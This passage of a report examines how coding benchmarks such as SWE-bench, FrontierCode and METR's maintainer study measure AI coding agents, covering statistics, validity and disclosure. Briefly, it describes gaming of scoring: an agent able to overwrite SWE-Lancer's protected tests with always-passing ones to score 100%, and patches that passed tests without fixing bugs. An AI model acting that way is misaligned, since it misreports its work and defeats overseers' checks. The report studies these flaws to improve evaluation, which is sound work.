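If 12 projects supplied equal shares of the 500 tasks, each would supply 41.7. Assuming for illustration that the correlation within a project, ρ, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + (41.7 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.07. The 500 tasks are then equivalent to about 500 ÷ 5.07 = 99 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.0 to 4.6 points. Adding tasks from the same projects would hardly help, because at this correlation even a million tasks from 12 equal projects would be equivalent to only 120 independent ones.

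The real projects contribute very unequal numbers of tasks, which makes the problem worse. The value to use for m in the formula is then the sum of the projects' squared task counts, divided by the total number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, this is 64,600 ÷ 500 = 129, mainly because Django contributes so many of the tasks.

| Correlation within a project | Standard error, equal projects | Standard error, real project sizes | Independent tasks the real 500 are worth |
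|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 500 |
| 0.03 | 3.1 points | 4.5 points | 103 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 points | 7.6 points | 36 |

Results by programming language give a rough idea of which correlations are realistic. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports resolved rates for eight language groups, each with 42 to 50 tasks. The spread of rates across those groups implies a correlation between tasks in the same group of about 0.03 for GPT-5.5 and about 0.02 for Claude Opus 4.7. Tasks from the same project share more than a language, so the correlation within a project may well be higher. Even a correlation of 0.03, combined with the real project sizes, more than doubles the standard error.

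This larger error applies to claims about other projects. For claims about only these 12 projects, the ordinary error of 2.0 points is enough. Comparisons between models are also less affected, because a project that is easy for both models raises both scores. But a comparison can still mislead if one model is unusually good at Django. If Model A beats Model B by 10 points on Django and trails it by 4 points on every other project, A will lead the benchmark by about 2.5 points even though it is worse on 11 of the 12 projects.

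### Do scores hold in other languages?

The table shows resolved rates for three of the 11 models in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, all with the same harness, OpenClaw.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | JavaScript and TypeScript | C and C++ | PHP | Ruby | Go | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.0% | 79.1% | 81.0% | 74.4% | 70.5% | 61.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 76.7% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 77.1% |
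| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 68.0% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 71.7% |

All three models do better in Java than in Python, and GPT-5.5's Python rate equals its overall rate. There is no sign of a general advantage for Python, although we might expect one because Python is very common in training data and benchmarks. With so few tasks per language, however, each rate could easily be ten points off.

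All 11 models did worst on Go. Go was also the worst language in *SWE-Trail* (2026), a study of how to collect training examples for coding agents, where the highest-scoring setup resolved 37% of the Go tasks and 66% overall. The two studies have the same number of tasks in every language except Python, so they probably used the same 42 Go tasks, and the second result is probably not independent confirmation of the first. Those tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to Go. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models rebuild whole programs from scratch, they passed an average of 38% of tests both for programs originally written in Go and for those written in Rust. This is only weak evidence about Go, because the models could write the new version in another language.

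The ranking of programming languages changes from one benchmark to the next. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) composes its tasks automatically from test runs, and *LoLBench* (2026) requires agents to develop whole modules of large systems.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | GPT-5.5's resolved rate | Rust, 93.0% | Go, 61.9% |
| *SWE-Nexus* | Average resolved rate | Java, 37.1% | JavaScript, 12.7% |
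| *LoLBench* | Best agent's resolved rate | Python, 32.0% | TypeScript, 0% |
| *ProgramBench* | Average share of tests passed, by language of the original program | Rust, 38.5% | C and C++, 27.7% |

Even within *LoLBench*, the ranking of languages depends on the measure. Python has the highest resolved rate, but agents passed an average of 48.5% of the tests for new behaviour in C and C++ and only 31.7% in Python. The 32.0% resolved rate is also uncertain, because it could represent just 8 of 25 tasks, and the same model resolved 8.0% in another harness.

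The choice of projects probably explains much of this disagreement. The C and C++ programs in *ProgramBench* include FFmpeg, which is video software, and GCC, a compiler that translates source code into programs a computer can run. *ProgramBench* attributes the low scores to the size and complexity of such projects rather than to the language.

Python does have a consistent lead in one kind of work, writing tests that reproduce a reported bug. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), it was the only language whose success rate was above the overall rate in all 12 combinations of model and method. The paper suggests that Python-only evaluations may overstate models' skill at this task, and mentions Python's large share of training data as a possible reason. The effects of language and exposure are hard to separate, since a model may have seen more Python in general, more of these Python projects, or both.

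Results may not hold even for other Python projects. *The Recall Trap* (2026) tested the effect of removing duplicate material when software selects code for a prompt of fixed length. This raised the resolved rate of GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but lowered it by 1.3 points on 79 Python tasks from another benchmark, SWE-PolyBench. The paper concludes that programming language does not determine whether the change helps. That is a little too confident, because with 79 tasks a true gain of seven points could still produce such a result. But the experiment does not support assuming that an improvement on SWE-bench Verified will work on Python code in general.

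### An issue is not a chat message

People who file an issue are writing to maintainers they don't know, and they often include the error message and code that reproduces the bug. A programmer talking to a chatbot may write only that the export fails on large files, and expect the chatbot to find the details or ask for them. In SWE-bench, the model can't ask anyone for more details.

Missing information probably matters more than a change in style. Rewording the issues barely lowered scores in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the new versions kept every requirement. Short requests usually omit some requirements, and the experiment does not show how well a model would perform without them.

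Benchmark designers have a reason to avoid short requests. If a request leaves something open, fixed tests may reject a reasonable answer, as happened with many SWE-bench tasks. Designers can reduce this risk by specifying more. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list which features to leave out, describe the hidden checks and require the new code to be at least 5,000 times faster. This detail makes the test fair, but few people write to a chatbot that way, so adding it to improve construct validity may weaken external validity.

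### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch that passes the tests must also get through a review before a project uses it. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reviews the patch and either merges it or asks for changes. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often patches that pass the SWE-bench tests would get through such a review.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For the main analysis, they saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected.

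The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The review differed from normal practice in two ways. The project's automatic checks were unavailable because the code was old, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them not to object if a patch came without new tests, which made the review easier for the models to pass.

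Reviewers don't always agree about which patches are good enough to merge. To measure this, METR mixed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once accepted, in with the models' patches. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a 34% merge rate would become an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

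METR's error margins don't account for uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human patches, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as strict with good patches from models as with good patches from people. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, which are in their own projects. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

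METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a side check of 31 such patches for 27 issues, it found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. The patches were not a random sample, and Aggarwal and Hu's later work suggests that unfair tests are more common than this. If so, the real gap is somewhat smaller.

### What the maintainers objected to

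The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the problem, had bugs of their own, or broke unrelated code. The benchmark's tests should have caught these faults. Other patches worked but were too long, did not follow the project's conventions, or had other quality problems. SWE-bench was not designed to measure those problems, so they limit what we can conclude from a score but do not make the score wrong.

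The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

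Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The study therefore measures how often someone could use a first attempt without changes, and METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches. A developer who replies "please follow our naming rules" might get usable patches from the same model much more often.

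The size of the gap also varied a great deal between projects:

| Project | Tasks | Maintainers | Adjusted gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 32 | 2 | 18.3 points | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 1 | 23.3 points | 4.1 |
| pytest | 19 | 1 | 43.1 points | 5.2 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between pytest and scikit-learn. But pytest had a single reviewer, so we can't tell whether the project has high standards or the reviewer was strict. The overall standard error of 2.7 points treats the patches as independent, although they came from three projects and five models attempted the same tasks. If we treat the three projects as a random sample, the average gap is 28 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 61. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated acceptance in these projects, but three projects are too few to estimate how much they would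 overstate it elsewhere.

METR is more cautious about the trend. The adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR counted only models that were the best when released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, came out in 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

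### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a newer benchmark that includes the maintainers' standards in its scoring. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but the model also receives the project's guidelines on testing and style.

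For each task, the maintainer lists requirements and marks some as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. If a model clears the blockers in 60% of its attempts and those patches average 85%, it scores 0.6 × 85% = 51%. The score is therefore lower than the share of patches Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, would count as mergeable.

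Ordinary tests check some requirements, and a language model judges others, such as readability. Another language model adapts the tests to the names in the patch, so that they don't reject a good patch over a function name. The scoring software also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there would not have caught the bug.

One task from a C++ project is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, the warning would be split. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. A test that only compared the printed text would have passed the patch, and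 some other maintainers might have too.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at the launch in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These numbers are not comparable with METR's merge rates, because the tasks are harder and the score is not a merge rate. Lu and colleagues write that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria. That is a plausible aim, but METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, so written criteria may not predict a reviewer's decision very well. Showing passing patches to maintainers who did not write the criteria would test this directly.

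Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes one of these models by citing its score of 50.0% on the 100 hardest tasks of FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. The tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the results, but takes them from Cognition's data. The benchmark's launch announcement is also inconsistent about its main accuracy claim, giving 81% both as the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-bench Pro and as the reduction in all scoring errors compared with other leading benchmarks.

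In October, the company released a second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It draws on 55% more projects than the first, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also has more requirements that a model must infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the model should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
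|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth on the new version, so the company did not design that version to favor it. There is also no sign that SWE-2 had been tuned to the old tasks in particular, since it led Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from, by about six points on both versions.

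The change is still a useful warning about external validity. The same company built both versions by much the same method, yet the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and SWE-2 grew from less than five points to more than 21. A customer who saw only the older scores could reasonably have thought the two models nearly equal. The projects, the size of the tasks and the standards all changed at once, so we can't tell which of them widened the gap.

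Stricter standards can change how models rank on the same tasks. In July, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported two solve rates for each model, a basic rate and a "tasteful" rate that adds design requirements. The benchmark comes from Snorkel, which sells data for training and testing AI.

| Model | Basic solve rate | "Tasteful" solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
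| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads by ten points on the basic rate but comes last on the rate that depends on Snorkel's idea of good taste. METR's maintainers had found a similar weakness in the earlier GPT-5, so the reversal is less likely to come only from Snorkel's preferences. GPT-5.5 is probably the better choice for a script that will run once, but a team that will maintain the code for years has more reason to choose Claude Fable 5.

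## What should a study of a chatbot do and report?

Advice on testing language models has multiplied since 2023. Sallou and colleagues addressed some of theirs to the companies that make chatbots, asking them to number versions clearly, keep old versions available, and offer a service that tells researchers whether a given project was in the training data. OpenAI's probe and BenchChecker could provide only indirect evidence of this. Researchers can't make companies offer such a service, so most of the advice concerns what researchers can do without one.

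### Where the guidance agrees and conflicts

Baltes and colleagues give the most complete advice for software engineering. Their guidelines, written by 22 researchers and last revised in June 2026, separate what a study must do from what it should do.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for benchmarks that test agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps. It divides construct validity into two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the skill being tested (task validity), and the scoring should pass an answer only if the agent completed the task (outcome validity). Of the ten benchmarks the paper assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the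 airline tasks, because the correct response to an impossible request was to leave the database unchanged. SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% by replacing every test with one that always passes.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only about half offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes one rule for people who publish rankings: "no leaderboard without an audit trail".

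| Guidance | Mainly for | Advice on exposure | Advice on scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sallou and colleagues | Researchers and model companies | Rewrite the code, use projects from several sources, search for copied code | Repeat runs and report the spread |
| Baltes and colleagues | Authors and reviewers of software engineering studies | Discuss it in every study, hide some tasks in new benchmarks | Justify the measure, repeat runs, sort failures by cause |
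| Zhu and colleagues | Builders and users of agent benchmarks | Build in protection against contamination | Check the tests, keep the answers out of the agent's reach |
| Bean and colleagues | Builders of any language model benchmark | Test for it, hide some tasks, look for the source material in common training data | Report uncertainty, analyse errors |
| Ganhotra | Publishers of rankings | Report the precautions against leakage | List what reviewers removed and what the tests silently require, add a score on the cleaner tasks |

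All five recommend some account of whether the model saw the tasks in training and how far to trust its score, but they disagree about which tasks to use. Baltes and colleagues require anyone who benchmarks a model to use an established benchmark or rigorously justify a new one, since shared tasks let readers compare studies. Bean and colleagues prefer new tasks, because old ones are more likely to be in the training data. For a chatbot, the case for new tasks is stronger, because two inflated scores are easy to compare but may mislead in the same way. As a compromise, both papers also recommend that anyone who adapts an old benchmark report results on the original and new versions side by side.

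The guidelines of Baltes and colleagues are also less strict than they first appear. They require a study to discuss possible contamination but only recommend that it repeat its runs. A researcher could therefore comply on both points by running every task once, saying so, and adding a paragraph about training data. The guidelines are lenient because they cover many kinds of study, including some where repetition is impractical. Repetition is practical when a study's main result is a chatbot's score, so such a study should repeat its runs.

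### A score belongs to a version, a harness and a date

Companies update chatbots without renaming them. Sallou and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% for one model and from 22% to 2% for the other. This does not necessarily mean the models got worse at programming, because a model that starts putting formatting marks around its code will fail the same check. But anyone who repeated a March experiment in June would have got a very different result.

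Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report the exact model version, the settings they chose and the date of the runs. Others may still be unable to repeat the work. OpenAI has supplied a "fingerprint" with each answer so that researchers can tell whether the system behind the model has changed, but they can't use it to go back to the old system.

Many papers omit version information that they could have recorded. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, and any accompanying code and data, for obstacles to repeating the work. Only 13.3% of the papers had none. Of the papers from 2025, 40.8% failed to give a clear version for a dataset, a model or a piece of software, compared with 32.2% over the whole period. The higher figure for 2025 may partly reflect a change in the sample, since the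 later papers come mostly from three conferences. Problems with access or licences affected 35.9% of all papers. This category included any paper that relied on a proprietary tool, so every study of ChatGPT would fall into it.

Some conferences award badges to papers whose materials are available or have passed a reviewer's check. By Siddiq and colleagues' counts, 21% of badged papers in 2025 had missing or incomplete code, against 34% of the rest. Problems with model versions were more common in badged papers, at 50% against 39%. That difference could be chance, since only 34 papers had badges, but a badge does not guarantee that a paper reports which model it used.

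Siddiq and colleagues looked for obstacles to reproduction but did not rerun the experiments. Baltes and colleagues cite a study by Angermeir and colleagues that did try to rerun experiments. Of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and supplied materials, all from two 2024 conferences, five supplied enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results.

Answers also vary when the model stays the same. Researchers often reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to zero, so that it always picks the most probable one. Some variation remains because graphics chips round their sums, and the order in which they add numbers can change from run to run. The same prompt might give a token a probability of 0.4001 the first time and 0.3999 the next. If another token has a probability of 0.4000 both times, the software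 picks that one on the second run, and everything it writes afterward may differ.

Results can vary widely between runs. In Sallou and colleagues' trial with Math-5, the middle half of the ten runs spanned 27.5 points of branch coverage, so a judgment of the model based on a single run would have depended heavily on which run it was.

Researchers can also summarise repeated runs in ways that sound alike and differ enormously. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts:

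chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that every attempt succeeds = pᵏ

If a chatbot has a 0.6 probability of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure is relevant to a programmer who can recognise a good answer among five, and the second to a company that wants to run the model unattended. A study therefore has to report how many attempts it allowed and how it chose among them.

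The harness also affects results, and a product's name doesn't identify it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the models are available through ChatGPT Work, Codex (its coding agent) and a programming interface, each of which may give the model different instructions and tools. The wording of a request matters too. Baltes and colleagues cite work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Companies sometimes change the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks in a web browser finished 1.9 times as fast as before, but the company had updated Codex at the same time, so the speedup reflects both changes.

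Safeguards complicate matters further. Anthropic sells one model under two names, with stricter safeguards on Claude Fable than on Claude Mythos. R&D World (2026) lists scores from Anthropic's own report on version 5:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 points |

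The safeguards seem to lower scores very little on bug repair and by a few points on command-line work, though part of the command-line difference could be chance. Fable 5 had no comparable score on the benchmark Program Bench. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model's safety filters blocked the tasks. So a researcher who tests "Claude" needs to name the product, and should report how many requests the safeguards refused or passed to another model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* does part of this by labelling its result "Max, Default Fallback", which gives the effort setting and how such requests were handled.

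### From a claim to a report

Suppose a company wants to know whether a chatbot can write unit tests for its Java programs. A study could test the claim that, given a class from a private Java business application, the chatbot writes tests that would catch faults introduced into that class later. This claim is better than "the chatbot writes good tests", which is too vague to check, because it specifies the target code and what makes a test good.

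A study's measure has to match its claim. Branch coverage, the usual choice, shows only which code the tests ran. A test could call the solver from Math-70 on the sine function, never compare the answer with π, and still cover the code. The researcher could instead plant small faults, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and measure the share that the tests catch. Tests that don't compile, or that fail on the original class, should score zero. Some planted changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could catch them, and someone should check a sample and remove any of these.

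Another advantage of planted faults is that the chatbot can't have seen them, even in a project it knows well, although it may remember the project's own tests. But planted faults may be easier to catch than the mistakes programmers actually make. Including a smaller set of real bugs would show how much this matters.

Before running the chatbot, the researcher should score an empty test file, which should catch nothing. This kind of check would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's scoring. A conventional test generator, such as EvoSuite for Java, is a more demanding baseline and shows whether the chatbot is worth its cost.

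The researcher might then choose 30 older public projects, 30 public projects that first appeared after the chatbot's release and 30 private projects, with five classes from each project. To separate familiarity from difficulty, the study also needs rewritten versions of both public groups, with names changed consistently and behaviour unchanged. The researcher should replace any project that shares most of its code or libraries with another on the list.

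The study should also run the same tasks on an open model with published training data, such as Olmo 3. The researcher can search that data to find which of the older projects are missing from it. If Olmo 3 also does much better on those projects than on the private ones, the older projects are probably just easier. Years later, when the chatbot may be gone, others can still rerun the public part of the study on Olmo 3.

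Three runs per class on different days would make 2,250 runs for the chatbot alone. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort cost $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. At that price, these runs would cost about $60,000, although writing tests for one class should be cheaper. If money is short, it is better to cut repeat runs than projects, because the claim is about other companies' code and repeat runs add no new code.

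The results below are invented, with an assumed standard deviation of 15 points among project averages within each group. Each project, rather than each class or run, counts as one observation in the intervals.

| Code | Planted faults caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Older public projects | 62% | 56% to 68% |
| The same, rewritten | 55% | 49% to 61% |
| New public projects | 54% | 48% to 60% |
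| The same, rewritten | 52% | 46% to 58% |
| Private projects | 48% | 42% to 54% |

The chatbot scores 14 points lower on private code than on older public code, with an interval from about 6 to 22, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Exposure to the older code in training may be one. Rewriting lowers the score by seven points on the older projects and two on the new ones, and familiarity might explain the five-point difference. If the effect of rewriting has a standard deviation of 10 points between projects, the interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 10. Exposure can't explain the six-point gap between new public code and private code, since neither was in the training data. That gap could be chance, or the private classes could be harder to test.

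Reading the failures would help explain a low score on private code. If most of the tests failed to compile because the harness had not given the model a class they needed, the score would be a poor measure of the model's skill at writing tests, and a different harness might fix the problem.

A conclusion that fits this evidence would give the dates, model version, harness and settings. It would state that the chatbot's tests caught 48% of planted faults (42% to 54%) in 150 classes from 30 private Java applications whose owners had agreed to take part. It would add that the chatbot scored higher on older public projects and that exposure may account for some of the difference. The company should plan around 48% if its programs resemble those 30, but cautiously, because companies that volunteer their code may have tidier code than most. The study would not support claims about Python or bug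 repair.

### Public tasks or private ones?

Other researchers could check the public part of this study by downloading the projects and running the tests, but they would have to take the private part on trust. Baltes and colleagues describe this as a drawback of keeping a benchmark private, which also requires a way to run the tests without leaking them. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues recommends both publishing the tasks and harness and preventing contamination, which publication makes harder.

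Private benchmarks are often small as well, because companies rarely sell access to their code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code licensed from companies. Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each of ten tasks, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, had the highest success rate, at 38.8% (31 of 80 runs). The 95% margin of error would be about 11 points either way if all the runs were independent, but closer to 30 if the eight runs on each task tended to succeed or fail together. The tasks, which involve billing, taxes and moving customers between systems, resemble many programmers' work better than Django issues do, but ten of them can't show how a model would do at another company.

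A benchmark that the model's own developer keeps private is even harder to trust. Ganhotra gives the example of Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the benchmark's composition or how it vetted the tasks. Readers don't know how many tasks there are, so they can't tell how much the 4.6-point difference means. It could easily be chance with 100 tasks, but it would be good evidence of progress with 2,000.

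A company can publish the number of its private tasks without leaking their content. It can also safely publish much of the audit trail that Ganhotra wants, such as how many projects the tasks come from, who reviewed them and how many the reviewers rejected. It can let an outside organisation inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. When it later replaces the tasks, it can publish the old ones so that others can check the old scores.

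Ganhotra wants publishers to list the hidden requirements in each benchmark's tests, such as the name `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. If the list for a public benchmark is online, the next model may train on it and pass for that reason. Publishers can avoid this by first repairing or removing the affected tasks, as Dan and colleagues did with SWE-bench Pro, and then publishing what they changed.

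It makes sense to use both public and private tasks. Public tasks let outsiders find faults in the tests, and outsiders found many of those in SWE-bench. Private tasks, prepared in the same way, show whether the public score holds on code that fewer people have seen. Testing can compromise the private tasks, however. A contract that forbids the chatbot's owner to train on the code would help protect them, as would using each task only a few times.

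### What developers disclose

Model developers have begun to mention memorisation alongside their own scores. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk next to the model's result on the public part of SWE-bench Pro (58.6%), with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" (quoted by Ganhotra). The note leaves out how many tasks are affected and whether GPT-5.5 had memorised any of them. Anthropic was more specific about Claude Opus 4.7, writing that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version.

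Ganhotra objects that the companies know enough to add footnotes but keep publishing the scores anyway. This criticism is fair when a company adds only a footnote. It is less fair to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic removed the flagged tasks and compared the models again. Readers got something close to the second score that Ganhotra asks for, although Anthropic designed and ran the screen itself.

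The November 2026 launches used newer benchmarks and raised new problems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's main coding comparison, in which GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. This is useful to someone choosing between the two. Outsiders can't check the result because Cognition's tasks are private, but at least the benchmark doesn't belong to OpenAI.

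OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. It noted that Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model had stepped in. The effect of leaving them out depends on how many tasks the benchmark has. If there were 100 tasks and Fable had passed 46 of the remaining 91, its reported score would be 51%, but its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 46% to 55%. With 1,000 tasks, the nine could move the score by less than a point. Studies should report such exclusions along with the total number of tasks.

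Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. No benchmark could verify this claim. Such work is closer to what customers want than a SWE-bench task is, but a reader can't tell how many migrations failed, how much the engineers did themselves, or how familiar the models were with Anthropic's code.

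An outside evaluation can fill part of this gap if it discloses the conditions under which it was done. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR states that Anthropic did not pay for the work, that it relied partly on information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. It also dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch, so the model customers received may differ from the one METR tested.
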